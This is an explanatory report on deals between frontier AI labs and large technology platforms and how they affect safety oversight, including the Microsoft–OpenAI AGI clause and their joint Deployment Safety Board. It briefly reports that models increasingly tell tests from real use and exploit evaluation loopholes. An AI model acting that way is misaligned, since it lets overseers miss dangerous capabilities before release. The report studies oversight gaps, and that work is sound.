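# Partnerships between frontier AI labs and large technology platforms, and their effect on safety oversight

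## What are these partnerships, and what is safety oversight?

Most frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, rely on a few very large technology platforms for money, computing power and customers. Frontier labs include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini but is itself part of Google. The platforms include Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Apple, each of which funds a lab, rents it computers or distributes its models to customers.

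Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Since then, labs and platforms have signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so a lab's decisions about when to release a model, and under what limits, now matter to its partners too. A platform could press a lab to release a model sooner, catch a danger the lab missed, or collect payment without influencing these decisions.

### Why a lab needs a platform

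Labs form these partnerships mainly to get computing power. A lab trains a model on many thousands of specialised chips and needs more to answer its customers. The data centres that house these chips cost billions of dollars and take years to build, and the platforms already own them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports figures from the company's S-1, the prospectus that a US company files before it sells shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. That was about four times the $2.4 billion it cost to serve customers, and about 60% of its $16.28 billion in revenue.

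A platform can meet this need as an investor, supplier or distributor. An investor gives the lab money in return for shares or convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. A supplier of computing power rents chips and data centres to the lab, usually under a compute commitment, which is a contract to buy a set amount of capacity over several years. A distributor offers the lab's models to its own customers. Amazon does this through Bedrock, Google through Vertex AI and Microsoft through its cloud, Azure. Anthropic pays each of them a fee on the sales.

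A lab can quickly come to depend on its partners for distribution. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), the cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

One firm can play all three roles and also compete with the lab. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, searched the prospectus for the seven largest US technology companies and found that Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Microsoft each invest in Anthropic, rent it computers, sell Claude and offer their own models. Apple appears in the prospectus with no stake and no supply contract. In its own deals with OpenAI and Google, Apple only distributes another company's model to people who own Apple devices.

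*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) models the industry as a graph in which organisations are the nodes and a directed edge runs from whoever provides something, such as chips, models or capital, to whoever receives it. The provider is upstream and usually has more influence. But when the edges form a loop, as when a platform invests in a lab that spends the money on the platform's computers, no organisation in the loop is clearly upstream.

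Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Adding it Up* that Amazon carries its Anthropic holdings on its books at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. A platform with this much at stake in a lab depends on the lab's growth and has its own reasons to dislike a long delay or a public scandal.

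Neither of the two independent labs still depends on a single supplier. Anthropic spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and manages them as a single pool, which should reduce any one partner's leverage. OpenAI has contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

### The main deals as of December 2026

The companies' own announcements are the best sources for the OpenAI deals. Microsoft set out its current terms in April 2026, and OpenAI and Amazon published matching figures for their deal in February. Foley gives the sums for Microsoft's investment and OpenAI's promised spending on Azure. Chain Store Age, a trade magazine, reports the growth of the Amazon cloud contract.

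Anthropic's stock market listing made its commitments public. The minimum sums in the table come from its amended prospectus of 2 November, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The figure for Amazon's investment comes from EconoTimes, which took it from Amazon's quarterly report. The figures for Google's, Microsoft's and Nvidia's investments come from *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Apple's two deals have no published price.

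| Deal | Date | Money | What the platform gets | What the lab gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | Since 2019; current terms April 2026 | $13bn invested; OpenAI to spend $250bn on Azure | Shares; non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032; capped revenue share through 2030; products normally ship first on Azure | Capital and computing; freedom to sell through any cloud |
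| Amazon–OpenAI | November 2025; larger deal February 2026 | $50bn investment ($15bn first, $35bn on conditions); $38bn cloud contract to grow by $100bn over eight years | A stake; exclusive third-party cloud distribution of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents; custom models for Amazon's products | 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip; Amazon's cloud customers |
| Amazon–Anthropic | Since 2023; larger deal April 2026 | $18bn invested by June 2026, $15bn more available; Anthropic to spend at least $110.0bn by April 2036 | Non-voting shares and convertible notes, with a 12% ceiling on ownership; fees on sales of Claude | Trainium chips; sales through Bedrock |
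| Google–Anthropic | New terms March and April 2026 | Up to $40bn ($10bn at once, $30bn on milestones); Anthropic to spend at least $121.3bn by July 2033 | Non-voting shares, with a 14.99% ceiling; fees on sales of Claude | Google's TPU chips; sales through Vertex AI |
| Microsoft and Nvidia–Anthropic | November 2025 | Up to $5bn from Microsoft and $10bn from Nvidia; Anthropic to spend at least $44.9bn with Microsoft by June 2033 | Stakes; Claude for Azure's customers; demand for Nvidia's chips | Azure capacity; a third large sales channel |
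| Apple–Google | January 2026 | Not public | Gemini models for Siri, Apple's assistant | A place on Apple's devices |
| Apple–OpenAI | June 2024 | Not public | ChatGPT answers within Siri | Access to Apple's users |

In all five deals that involve an investment, the lab promises to spend more with the platform than the platform invests. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the investment arrives early and the spending buys computing over seven years or more. Anthropic must pay minimum amounts to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, and if it spends less than it promised Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can end the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. With Microsoft, it can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

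The figures also change. Google's minimum rose from $114.5 billion in the prospectus of 26 October to $121.3 billion a week later. In September, before the prospectus came out, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) counted a little over $180 billion of compute commitments, based on Anthropic's own announcements. The November filing listed $895.4 billion of compute and infrastructure, including chip leases. Some of the gap comes from contracts that Anthropic signed or enlarged in between, but much of it comes from commitments that Anthropic had not announced.

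Much about these partnerships is still undisclosed. Cape Fear Advisors compared the prospectus with everything that Anthropic's partners filed in 2026 and found eighteen relationships, only four of which had both parties named in both sets of documents. Alphabet, for example, calls its counterparty "a private company". Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic redacted large parts of the commercial agreements it filed, including the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity units tied to Amazon's. Rijo's inventory of the October exhibits includes financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom, but no cloud hosting contract. This omission matters for safety oversight because a hosting contract is the most likely place to find who may suspend a model or inspect its traffic.

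### The parts of safety oversight

Safety oversight means the people, rules and checks that can examine, delay, restrict or stop the development or use of a model. It has five main parts, and a platform can influence some of them far more easily than others.

Oversight starts with the lab's safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to the tests and safeguards a model needs before it can proceed. For example, the lab tests before release whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the tests cannot rule that out, the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, records that several companies could not rule this out in 2025 and released new models with extra safeguards. Twelve companies published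 or updated such frameworks that year.

A framework's strength depends on the people who can amend or waive it, which makes the governing board important. Directors can overrule managers, and whoever elects the directors has influence over them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, generally has the power to elect a majority of the board, while the company's strategic partners hold mainly non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

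Outside testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, examine models independently but usually need the lab's permission. Their work has become harder. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities can go unnoticed before release.

If tests before release catch less, oversight depends more on monitoring after release. This includes abuse monitoring (software or people checking requests and answers for signs of misuse), incident handling, and the power to cut off a customer. Platforms are probably more directly involved in this part of oversight than in any other, because a customer's request may run on a platform's machines.

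The fifth part is law, which can require a lab or a platform to do what it might otherwise skip. Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management was still voluntary as of early 2026, though a few jurisdictions were starting to require some practices by law.

### How a deal could change oversight

The most visible route is a formal right, such as a vote, a board seat, a veto, a licence, or a place on a joint review body. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint body in 2021, the Deployment Safety Board, to review models before release. Rights of this kind can slow a lab down or speed it up, depending on who uses them and why. Microsoft's licence lets it put OpenAI's models into its own products, so two companies make release decisions about the same model. Amazon and Google have limited influence as Anthropic shareholders because their ownership is capped and their stock carries no vote.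 But Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which gives a lab that wants the money a reason to increase its sales sooner.

Financial dependence can influence a lab's decisions even when the platform has no rights over the lab and makes no requests. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", because it has to meet its commitments. Its customers can generally reduce their use or leave at short notice. A company in that position has a constant reason to release its next model on time.

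The same deals can also make it easier for a lab to delay a model, because a lab with cash in reserve can better afford a late release than one that depends on its next funding round. At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, some of which came from the platforms, against $69.8 billion due on all its compute and infrastructure commitments over the following twelve months. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question that can't be settled from the size of the commitments.

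Partnerships can also split responsibility. One company trains the model, a second runs it and a third may build it into a product, and each can assume that another has done the checking. One of Cen and colleagues' reasons for mapping the industry is that responsibility and liability fragment when many organisations jointly produce and deploy a system. Harm can come from a gap between two contracts that each look sensible alone, even without bad faith or pressure. A careful contract can instead give a named company a duty that nobody had before.

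Partnerships can also improve monitoring if the companies share what they know. A cloud company knows things about its customers that a lab does not, such as who pays and from where, and may spot misuse that would look innocent in a single conversation. The lab knows the model's weaknesses. Privacy terms or commercial caution may stop them from sharing this information, leaving each with only part of the evidence, and under some arrangements for deleting requests, neither may be able to review past use at all. Hosting creates another risk because a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, may have to be stored on a partner's machines, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards.

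Finally, a platform can act as a second reviewer. It has its own reputation and lawyers, and it may run its own tests before offering a model to customers. This review is most useful when the platform's reviewers are not the lab's staff, they see the evidence in time, and the platform can refuse the model without losing too much. Refusing is harder for a platform that has promised the model to its customers and holds billions of dollars of the lab's stock. It is easier for a platform that offers several labs' models, because it can drop one and still sell the others.

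### What would count as evidence

All of these routes are plausible, but incentives can be used to explain any outcome. Someone could attribute a quick release to the partner's money or a delay to its caution. Good evidence that a partnership affected safety oversight is a decision that went differently because of the partner, such as one about a release date, a round of testing, a safeguard, a customer or the withdrawal of a model.

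If a platform's reviewers found a flaw and the lab delayed a launch planned for that week until engineers had fixed it, that would count in favour of the partnership. It would count against the partnership if a lab cut a test short, over the objections of its own safety staff, to meet a date it had promised a platform. Each case involves a particular decision, something the partner did or was due to receive, and some reason to think the lab would otherwise have acted differently. The last of these is the hardest to find, and the best sources are testimony, internal messages and documents from the time.

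Contracts and filings establish what a partner may do and what a lab owes. They are often the firmest documents available, but they don't show whether a partnership has affected a model. Cen and colleagues write that dependencies create power, which seems right, but power that nobody has used has not yet had an effect. Measurements can come closer to showing one. If the same model refuses a dangerous request on one cloud and answers it on another, the distributor has affected how the model responds, even if no one meant it to.

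A serious objection to so strict a standard is that it can miss influence that leaves no record. A lab's managers may know what a large partner wants and plan accordingly, without anyone sending an email or overruling a decision. Such influence would be the most effective and the least visible. A lack of documented cases therefore does not prove that partnerships are harmless, but an incentive alone still should not count as a case. How much weight the lack of cases deserves depends on how thoroughly anyone has been able to investigate. It deserves very little where the companies have redacted the terms of their agreements, and more where a court has obtained the emails and questioned the people who wrote them under oath.

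## What did Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI let each side do?

Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement several times since 2019, and for years outsiders knew only what the two companies chose to announce. More became known after Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its mission as a nonprofit. The case, which went to trial in spring 2026, made contracts, memos and private messages public. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the documents. Musk's side selected them to support its claims, which is a bigger concern for isolated emails than for contract terms.

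The table compares the five main versions of the contracts. The early terms come from court documents and press reports, and the later ones from the joint announcements that Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI published in October 2025 and April 2026. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI system that can do most human work. An application programming interface (API) lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software.

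| Version | Exclusivity | Licence | Revenue share | Who could decide what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019, $1bn | OpenAI uses only Microsoft's cloud | Commercial use of "pre-AGI" technology | Not public | OpenAI's board can declare AGI; Microsoft can block mergers, dissolution and restructuring |
| March 2021, up to $2bn | No change made public | No change made public | Not public | The companies set up a joint safety board the same year |
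| January 2023, $10bn | OpenAI still uses only Microsoft's cloud | Access through 2030, with AGI as the reported exception | Not public | OpenAI's board still declares AGI, reportedly under a profit test |
| October 2025, stake of about 27% | OpenAI can buy computing anywhere; its API runs on Azure, with an exception for US national security customers | Exclusive until AGI; covers models and products through 2032, including those built after AGI | OpenAI pays until a panel verifies AGI; Microsoft also pays OpenAI | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it |
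| 27 April 2026 | None, but products normally ship first on Azure | Non-exclusive, through 2032 | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing | OpenAI chooses where to sell; nothing turns on AGI |

### The 2019 deal and the merger veto

Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI came with an option on a second billion. The money went into a new company under OpenAI's nonprofit, and this company limited how much investors could earn. *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* lists a 2018 term sheet with a warning to investors that OpenAI's duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. The nonprofit's directors owed their legal duties only to the nonprofit.

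The cap on Microsoft's return was looser than it sounds. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining". She also expected Microsoft to earn far more from Azure than from any capped return if OpenAI succeeded. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, later testified that the company had received about $9.5 billion in revenue from the relationship, Quartz reports.

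The licence gave Microsoft the technology but no control over OpenAI's own releases. In October 2020, after Microsoft licensed the language model GPT-3, Altman texted Musk that Microsoft had a copy to use in its own products and that OpenAI would "retain autonomy to release our work ourselves". Each company could therefore release the model on its own schedule, subject to whatever their joint safety board could later require.

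Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it had power over the company's structure. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found in the filings, investors had to approve "Major Decisions", which included mergers, dissolution, payouts to partners and changes to the company's structure. Votes were proportional to money invested, and Microsoft had invested 85% of the total, so none of these decisions could pass without its approval.

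That power conflicted with OpenAI's charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018. In the charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team and now runs Anthropic, had pushed for that promise. Tech Brew, summarising a magazine investigation that drew on Amodei's notes, reports that keeping it was his top safety demand in the Microsoft negotiations.

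By Amodei's account, Altman agreed to the demand. Then, as the deal was closing in June 2019, Amodei discovered a term that let Microsoft block any merger. He later said that it betrayed 80% of the charter. He recalls that Altman denied the term existed, and kept denying it after Amodei read it aloud to him, until a colleague confirmed it. Altman says he does not remember this. The June 2019 memo records the veto, but the story of the confrontation depends largely on the account of Amodei, who is now a direct competitor.

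It is harder to judge how far the veto weakened the promise. OpenAI could have stopped its own work, or lent researchers to the other project, without merging. But it needed Microsoft's consent to merge into a safer rival, or to dissolve and hand over its assets. Microsoft would have had to give up its investment to help a competitor, quite possibly Google. OpenAI never invoked the promise, so Microsoft never had to make that choice.

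### From the second investment to the recapitalisation

Little is known about the 2021 deal beyond its size. The companies did not disclose it until January 2023. During the negotiations, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can" and that OpenAI was happy to move significantly from the term sheet. His message shows that he was eager for the investment, but not which terms he gave up.

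The 2023 deal was much larger. A memo to Microsoft's board that January set a target return of $92 billion on its total investment of $13 billion, according to California Insider. The target would rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until OpenAI had paid it. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*, quoted a colleague who described the deal as OpenAI "lending the company to Microsoft" until it had earned enough to pay Microsoft back. That fairly describes where the profits would go, but it wrongly suggests that Microsoft was in charge, since OpenAI's board dismissed Altman ten months after the deal without consulting Microsoft.

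Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's sole cloud provider in January 2025 but kept exclusive rights to the API, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Until October 2025 it also had a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft new computing contracts before going to other providers.

OpenAI then wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Wetter testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board, but that its approval rights from 2019 covered the conversion. A large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI converting by the end of 2025. Microsoft could have stopped both the conversion and the investment by withholding consent.

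Microsoft consented to the deal and received a stake worth about $135 billion, rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 and OpenAI's promise to spend another $250 billion on Azure. GeekWire's documents do not include a threat by Microsoft to block the deal, and Microsoft had little need to make one. The deal also freed OpenAI from the right of first refusal and let it develop products with other companies.

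Three of the October 2025 terms affect safety oversight more directly:

- Microsoft's research rights covered models that OpenAI intended only for internal use or research, until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. If OpenAI kept a model from the public because it was dangerous, Microsoft would apparently still have had rights in it.
- OpenAI could publish the weights of models that met certain "capability criteria". The companies did not explain the criteria, which could serve to keep dangerous models off the internet or simply to protect valuable ones from competitors.
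- Microsoft could now pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power, set well above what developers used to train the leading models of the time.

### How the AGI clause worked

When OpenAI announced the 2019 deal, it said it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI's board declared that the company had built AGI, Microsoft would lose its claim to any later technology.

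Accounts differ on what Microsoft would lose under the AGI clause. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) says its commercial rights would become void, while GeekWire says it would lose access to future models. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, reported that Microsoft had access through 2030 and that the only risk was OpenAI's board deciding to cut it off. But a source quoted in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* said that Microsoft would get anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If that source is right, the clause was weaker than most people believed.

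The clause also needed a definition of AGI. The 2019 contract, which became public at the trial, defined it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (*Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*). This definition closely follows OpenAI's charter and is very hard to apply. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could tell that a system met it before companies had put the system to work, and points out that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define.

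The 2023 agreement reportedly added a profit threshold for AGI. Willison recounts that the news site The Information reported in December 2024 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, those profits were about $100 billion. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. Because the reported test was the ability to generate the money, OpenAI might not have had to earn it first, but someone would still have had to show that it could.

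On this definition, OpenAI could not have cut Microsoft off until it could pay Microsoft in full. Microsoft's target return of $92 billion would have made up most of the total. That target was due to grow by 20% a year, so the AGI test would have become harder to meet each year if it tracked what investors were owed.

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI, because an independent panel of experts would have to confirm its declaration. Microsoft would also have lost much less from a confirmed declaration than under the earlier terms, since its licence now covered models built after AGI. It would still have lost its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's research methods.

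In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. Their April announcement doesn't mention AGI. It gives fixed end dates for the licence and the revenue share, and says that OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley both take those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and it is difficult to read them any other way.

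### Was the clause a safety device or a bargaining chip?

The clause probably began as a safety device. Two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had written to Musk in 2017 that the company's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". The clause left the decision about the most powerful systems to a board that owed no duty to investors. The board could have kept such a system out of Microsoft's products, however much Microsoft had paid.

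But the clause would have done little to make AGI safe. Its reported terms did not require OpenAI to test a system further after declaring it to be AGI, or to delay its release. The clause determined who could sell the system, and OpenAI could have kept selling it. It was also tied to economic performance, but a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers long before it outperformed people at most paid work. Microsoft would have kept its rights to that model. The profit test made this worse, because it is hard to prove that a system can generate $100 billion before many people are using it.

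There is better evidence that the AGI clause served as a bargaining chip. Microsoft wanted secure access to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI wanted approval for its conversion. Holmes and colleagues reported that the two companies were fighting over AGI during their 2025 negotiations. The October agreement then settled both Microsoft's access and OpenAI's conversion. No published document describes a direct swap, but OpenAI had little else that Microsoft wanted so badly. The clause therefore affected the partnership even though OpenAI never declared AGI, but nothing in the record connects it to a decision to test, delay or restrict a model.

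Replacing the AGI clause with fixed dates removed a conflict of interest. While money depended on AGI, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration, so neither could be trusted to judge impartially how capable the technology had become.

Removing the AGI clause also took away two possible checks. One was the expert panel, an outside body with a contractual role in judging OpenAI's most advanced systems, though its only task was to verify AGI. The other was the OpenAI board's ability to end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI. If the board thinks a model is too dangerous to share before 2032, it will need another ground for withholding it. The October 2025 terms gave Microsoft models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the companies did not define and did not repeat in April 2026. It is unclear whether that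 condition still applies.

### How Amazon's investment ended the exclusivity

By early 2026, Microsoft's remaining exclusivity covered OpenAI's API. Any API product that OpenAI developed with another company had to run on Azure, while non-API products could run on any cloud. Amazon's deal in February came very close to breaking this restriction.

Along with its investment of up to $50 billion, Amazon agreed to build what the companies called a Stateful Runtime Environment, which would offer OpenAI's models through Amazon's Bedrock service. A stateful system keeps context, remembers earlier work and can use other software. This makes it better suited to AI agents that carry out long tasks than a stateless API, which ends the connection after answering each request.

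In a joint statement on the day of the Amazon announcement, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that Azure was still the only cloud for stateless APIs, including any stateless requests from the work with Amazon. OpenAI's agent platform, Frontier, would also stay on Azure even when Amazon sold it. This left the stateful service for Amazon. But the same models would power both kinds of service, and customers building agents would have good reason to choose the stateful one, which Microsoft didn't control.

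The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that Microsoft soon came to fear OpenAI's plans with Amazon would breach the Azure contract. According to Foley, Microsoft suggested it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly negotiated a settlement themselves over several weeks.

In the settlement, OpenAI won the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider. In exchange, Microsoft no longer has to give OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). The Decoder reports that the share had been 20%.

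Amazon's investment in OpenAI also has conditions. GeekWire examined the filings and found that Amazon can buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time, but that two events would require it to: a stock market listing by OpenAI and a milestone that the companies redacted. The commitment expires at the end of 2028, or sooner if the two companies' collaboration agreement ends. That agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what would release Amazon from the commitment.

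Tom's Hardware relays a report that the payment may depend on OpenAI reaching an "AGI milestone". Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals that end when it reaches AGI. That doesn't quite rule out the report, because a deal could pay out at AGI without ending. If the redacted milestone is AGI, OpenAI would have a financial reason to reach AGI sooner or to claim that it had.

### What the present terms allow

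OpenAI's products must now ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Foley paraphrases this as Microsoft being unable *or* unwilling, which would let OpenAI launch elsewhere as soon as Microsoft refused a product. Read literally, however, the exception requires both conditions, so Microsoft could hold up a launch by refusing a product it was able to support.

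The difference between these readings would matter if Microsoft's own reviewers objected to a model on safety grounds. On Foley's reading, OpenAI would lose one sales channel if they refused the model, but could launch it on Amazon's cloud the same day. On the literal reading, Microsoft might be able to delay the launch everywhere. The announcement does not make clear which reading is right, and there is no public sign that the companies have had to resolve the question.

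Because Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, OpenAI can license the same technology to others. OpenAI still pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue. In *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), PitchBook puts the cap on these payments at $38 billion and expects OpenAI to reach it around 2028. After that, Microsoft would gain from OpenAI's growth mainly as a shareholder and cloud supplier.

Neither the October 2025 nor the April 2026 announcement mentions the merger veto. Microsoft may have lost it when OpenAI converted, or it may have negotiated a new version as the holder of more than a quarter of the company.

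### Do several partners weaken any one partner's hold?

OpenAI is clearly less dependent on Microsoft in some ways. In 2019 it could not use another cloud, and for several years it had no practical alternative if Microsoft objected to its plans. Now it can move work and sales between Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that this gives the company "resilience". The April settlement is good evidence for her view, because Microsoft changed its contract with OpenAI after OpenAI signed a deal that Microsoft thought might breach it.

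Microsoft still has a strong position because of its stake in OpenAI and OpenAI's Azure contract. Windows Central reports that OpenAI named its dependence on Microsoft as a business risk in a 2026 document for investors. OpenAI said that such documents had included similar language for years and that Microsoft would remain a critical partner.

OpenAI has promised to spend money with Amazon in addition to what it owes Microsoft, so it needs more revenue than it did when it had one partner. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon would welcome a delay that hurt OpenAI's sales, even if they compete with each other.

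Microsoft has also become less dependent on OpenAI, partly by investing in Anthropic. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, says Microsoft can now choose the best models from several labs, while OpenAI "has to be the best of the best" to attract cloud companies. That gives OpenAI another reason to release its strongest models quickly, but Microsoft can also refuse one more easily.

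## Did the joint Microsoft-OpenAI safety board work?

Microsoft could release OpenAI's models on its own schedule, so the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was supposed to put both companies' releases through a single review. Most of what outsiders know about the board comes from insiders' accounts of people bypassing it or trying to.

### What the board was for

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a safety policy statement for that autumn's AI Safety Summit in Britain. The two companies had agreed that a model reaching certain capability thresholds needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably means a launch inside another product, such as Microsoft's search engine Bing. Microsoft did not say what the thresholds were.

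For each review, staff documented the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The evidence could include evaluations by outsiders and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The board also looked at what a new model could do, since its makers may not know this when training ends. Microsoft then reviewed each product separately, because a product can have safeguards that the model alone lacks. An OpenAI model in Bing should therefore have passed two reviews, one joint and one by Microsoft alone.

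According to Microsoft, the companies set up this process in 2021, before any law required it, and used it on several frontier models, including GPT-4. In describing it, Microsoft did not name the board's members, give a voting rule, or say whether the board had ever turned a model down or what happened when the companies disagreed. If either company could veto a launch, the board was a real check, but if both had to agree to block one, either company could have overridden the other's objection.

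### The 2022 test in India

In February 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a Bing chat feature "based on earlier models", code-named Sydney, in India in late 2020. According to Fortune (2023), a user in India reported hostile replies from Sydney on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Microsoft confirmed to the magazine that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Microsoft had apparently also tested the bot in Indonesia that month, according to The Decoder.

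The dispute is about which model Sydney ran on in November 2022, and whether the board had cleared it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August, and Microsoft's search team later wrote that OpenAI had shared its next-generation model with them that summer. So Microsoft could have used GPT-4 by November, though that doesn't prove it did.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made the allegation public in The New York Times in June 2024. Some OpenAI employees believed that the Bing test in India contained an unreleased version of GPT-4, and Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the joint safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely and did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching it more widely.

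Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this, saying that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. His mention of a predecessor is hard to reconcile with a statement eight months earlier, in which Microsoft dated the joint board's process to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed. The board may have changed its name or form in between, but Shaw did not explain the difference in his reported remarks.

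For a while the denial made the charge look weak. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) pointed out that the charge was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it. The newsletter also suggested that details were scarce because OpenAI's employees had signed agreements that stopped them from saying more.

Later accounts support Kokotajlo. According to a summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey wrote in a book about OpenAI that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, and that Sam Altman had not told OpenAI's directors. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Altman had briefed the directors for hours in December 2022 without mentioning India. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, found out as she left the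 meeting, when an employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" there. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

Farrow and Marantz call the system "an early version of ChatGPT", while Hagey calls it GPT-4. Both descriptions contradict Shaw, who had ruled out every OpenAI model. Microsoft may since have changed its position. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the use of GPT-4 after the New Yorker article came out, but quotes no statement from Microsoft, so the wording and date of any correction are uncertain. Madhyamam adds that OpenAI had advised against the test. It may be confusing the test with the public launch three months later, before which OpenAI did reportedly warn Microsoft.

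Microsoft probably did test an OpenAI model on users in India before the board had cleared it. Several people who worked at OpenAI say the board had not approved the test. Shaw reportedly disputed which model Microsoft used, but he did not say that the board had approved the test. But the accounts are not fully independent. Hilton and Kokotajlo signed the same open letter in 2024, and Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him. The board's minutes are not public, and the trial testimony that reporters have linked to the board concerns a later model.

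If the model was GPT-4, the timing was bad. OpenAI has said it spent about six months after training making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. A November test would have fallen in the middle of that work, and the people in India who used the chatbot did not know what they were trying out.

### Approvals the board had not given

OpenAI, like Microsoft, treated the joint board's approval as optional. At the December 2022 meeting, Altman assured OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved several features of the forthcoming GPT-4 (three "somewhat controversial" enhancements, according to Hagey). Helen Toner, a director who specialised in AI policy, asked for the documents and learned that the joint board had approved only one.

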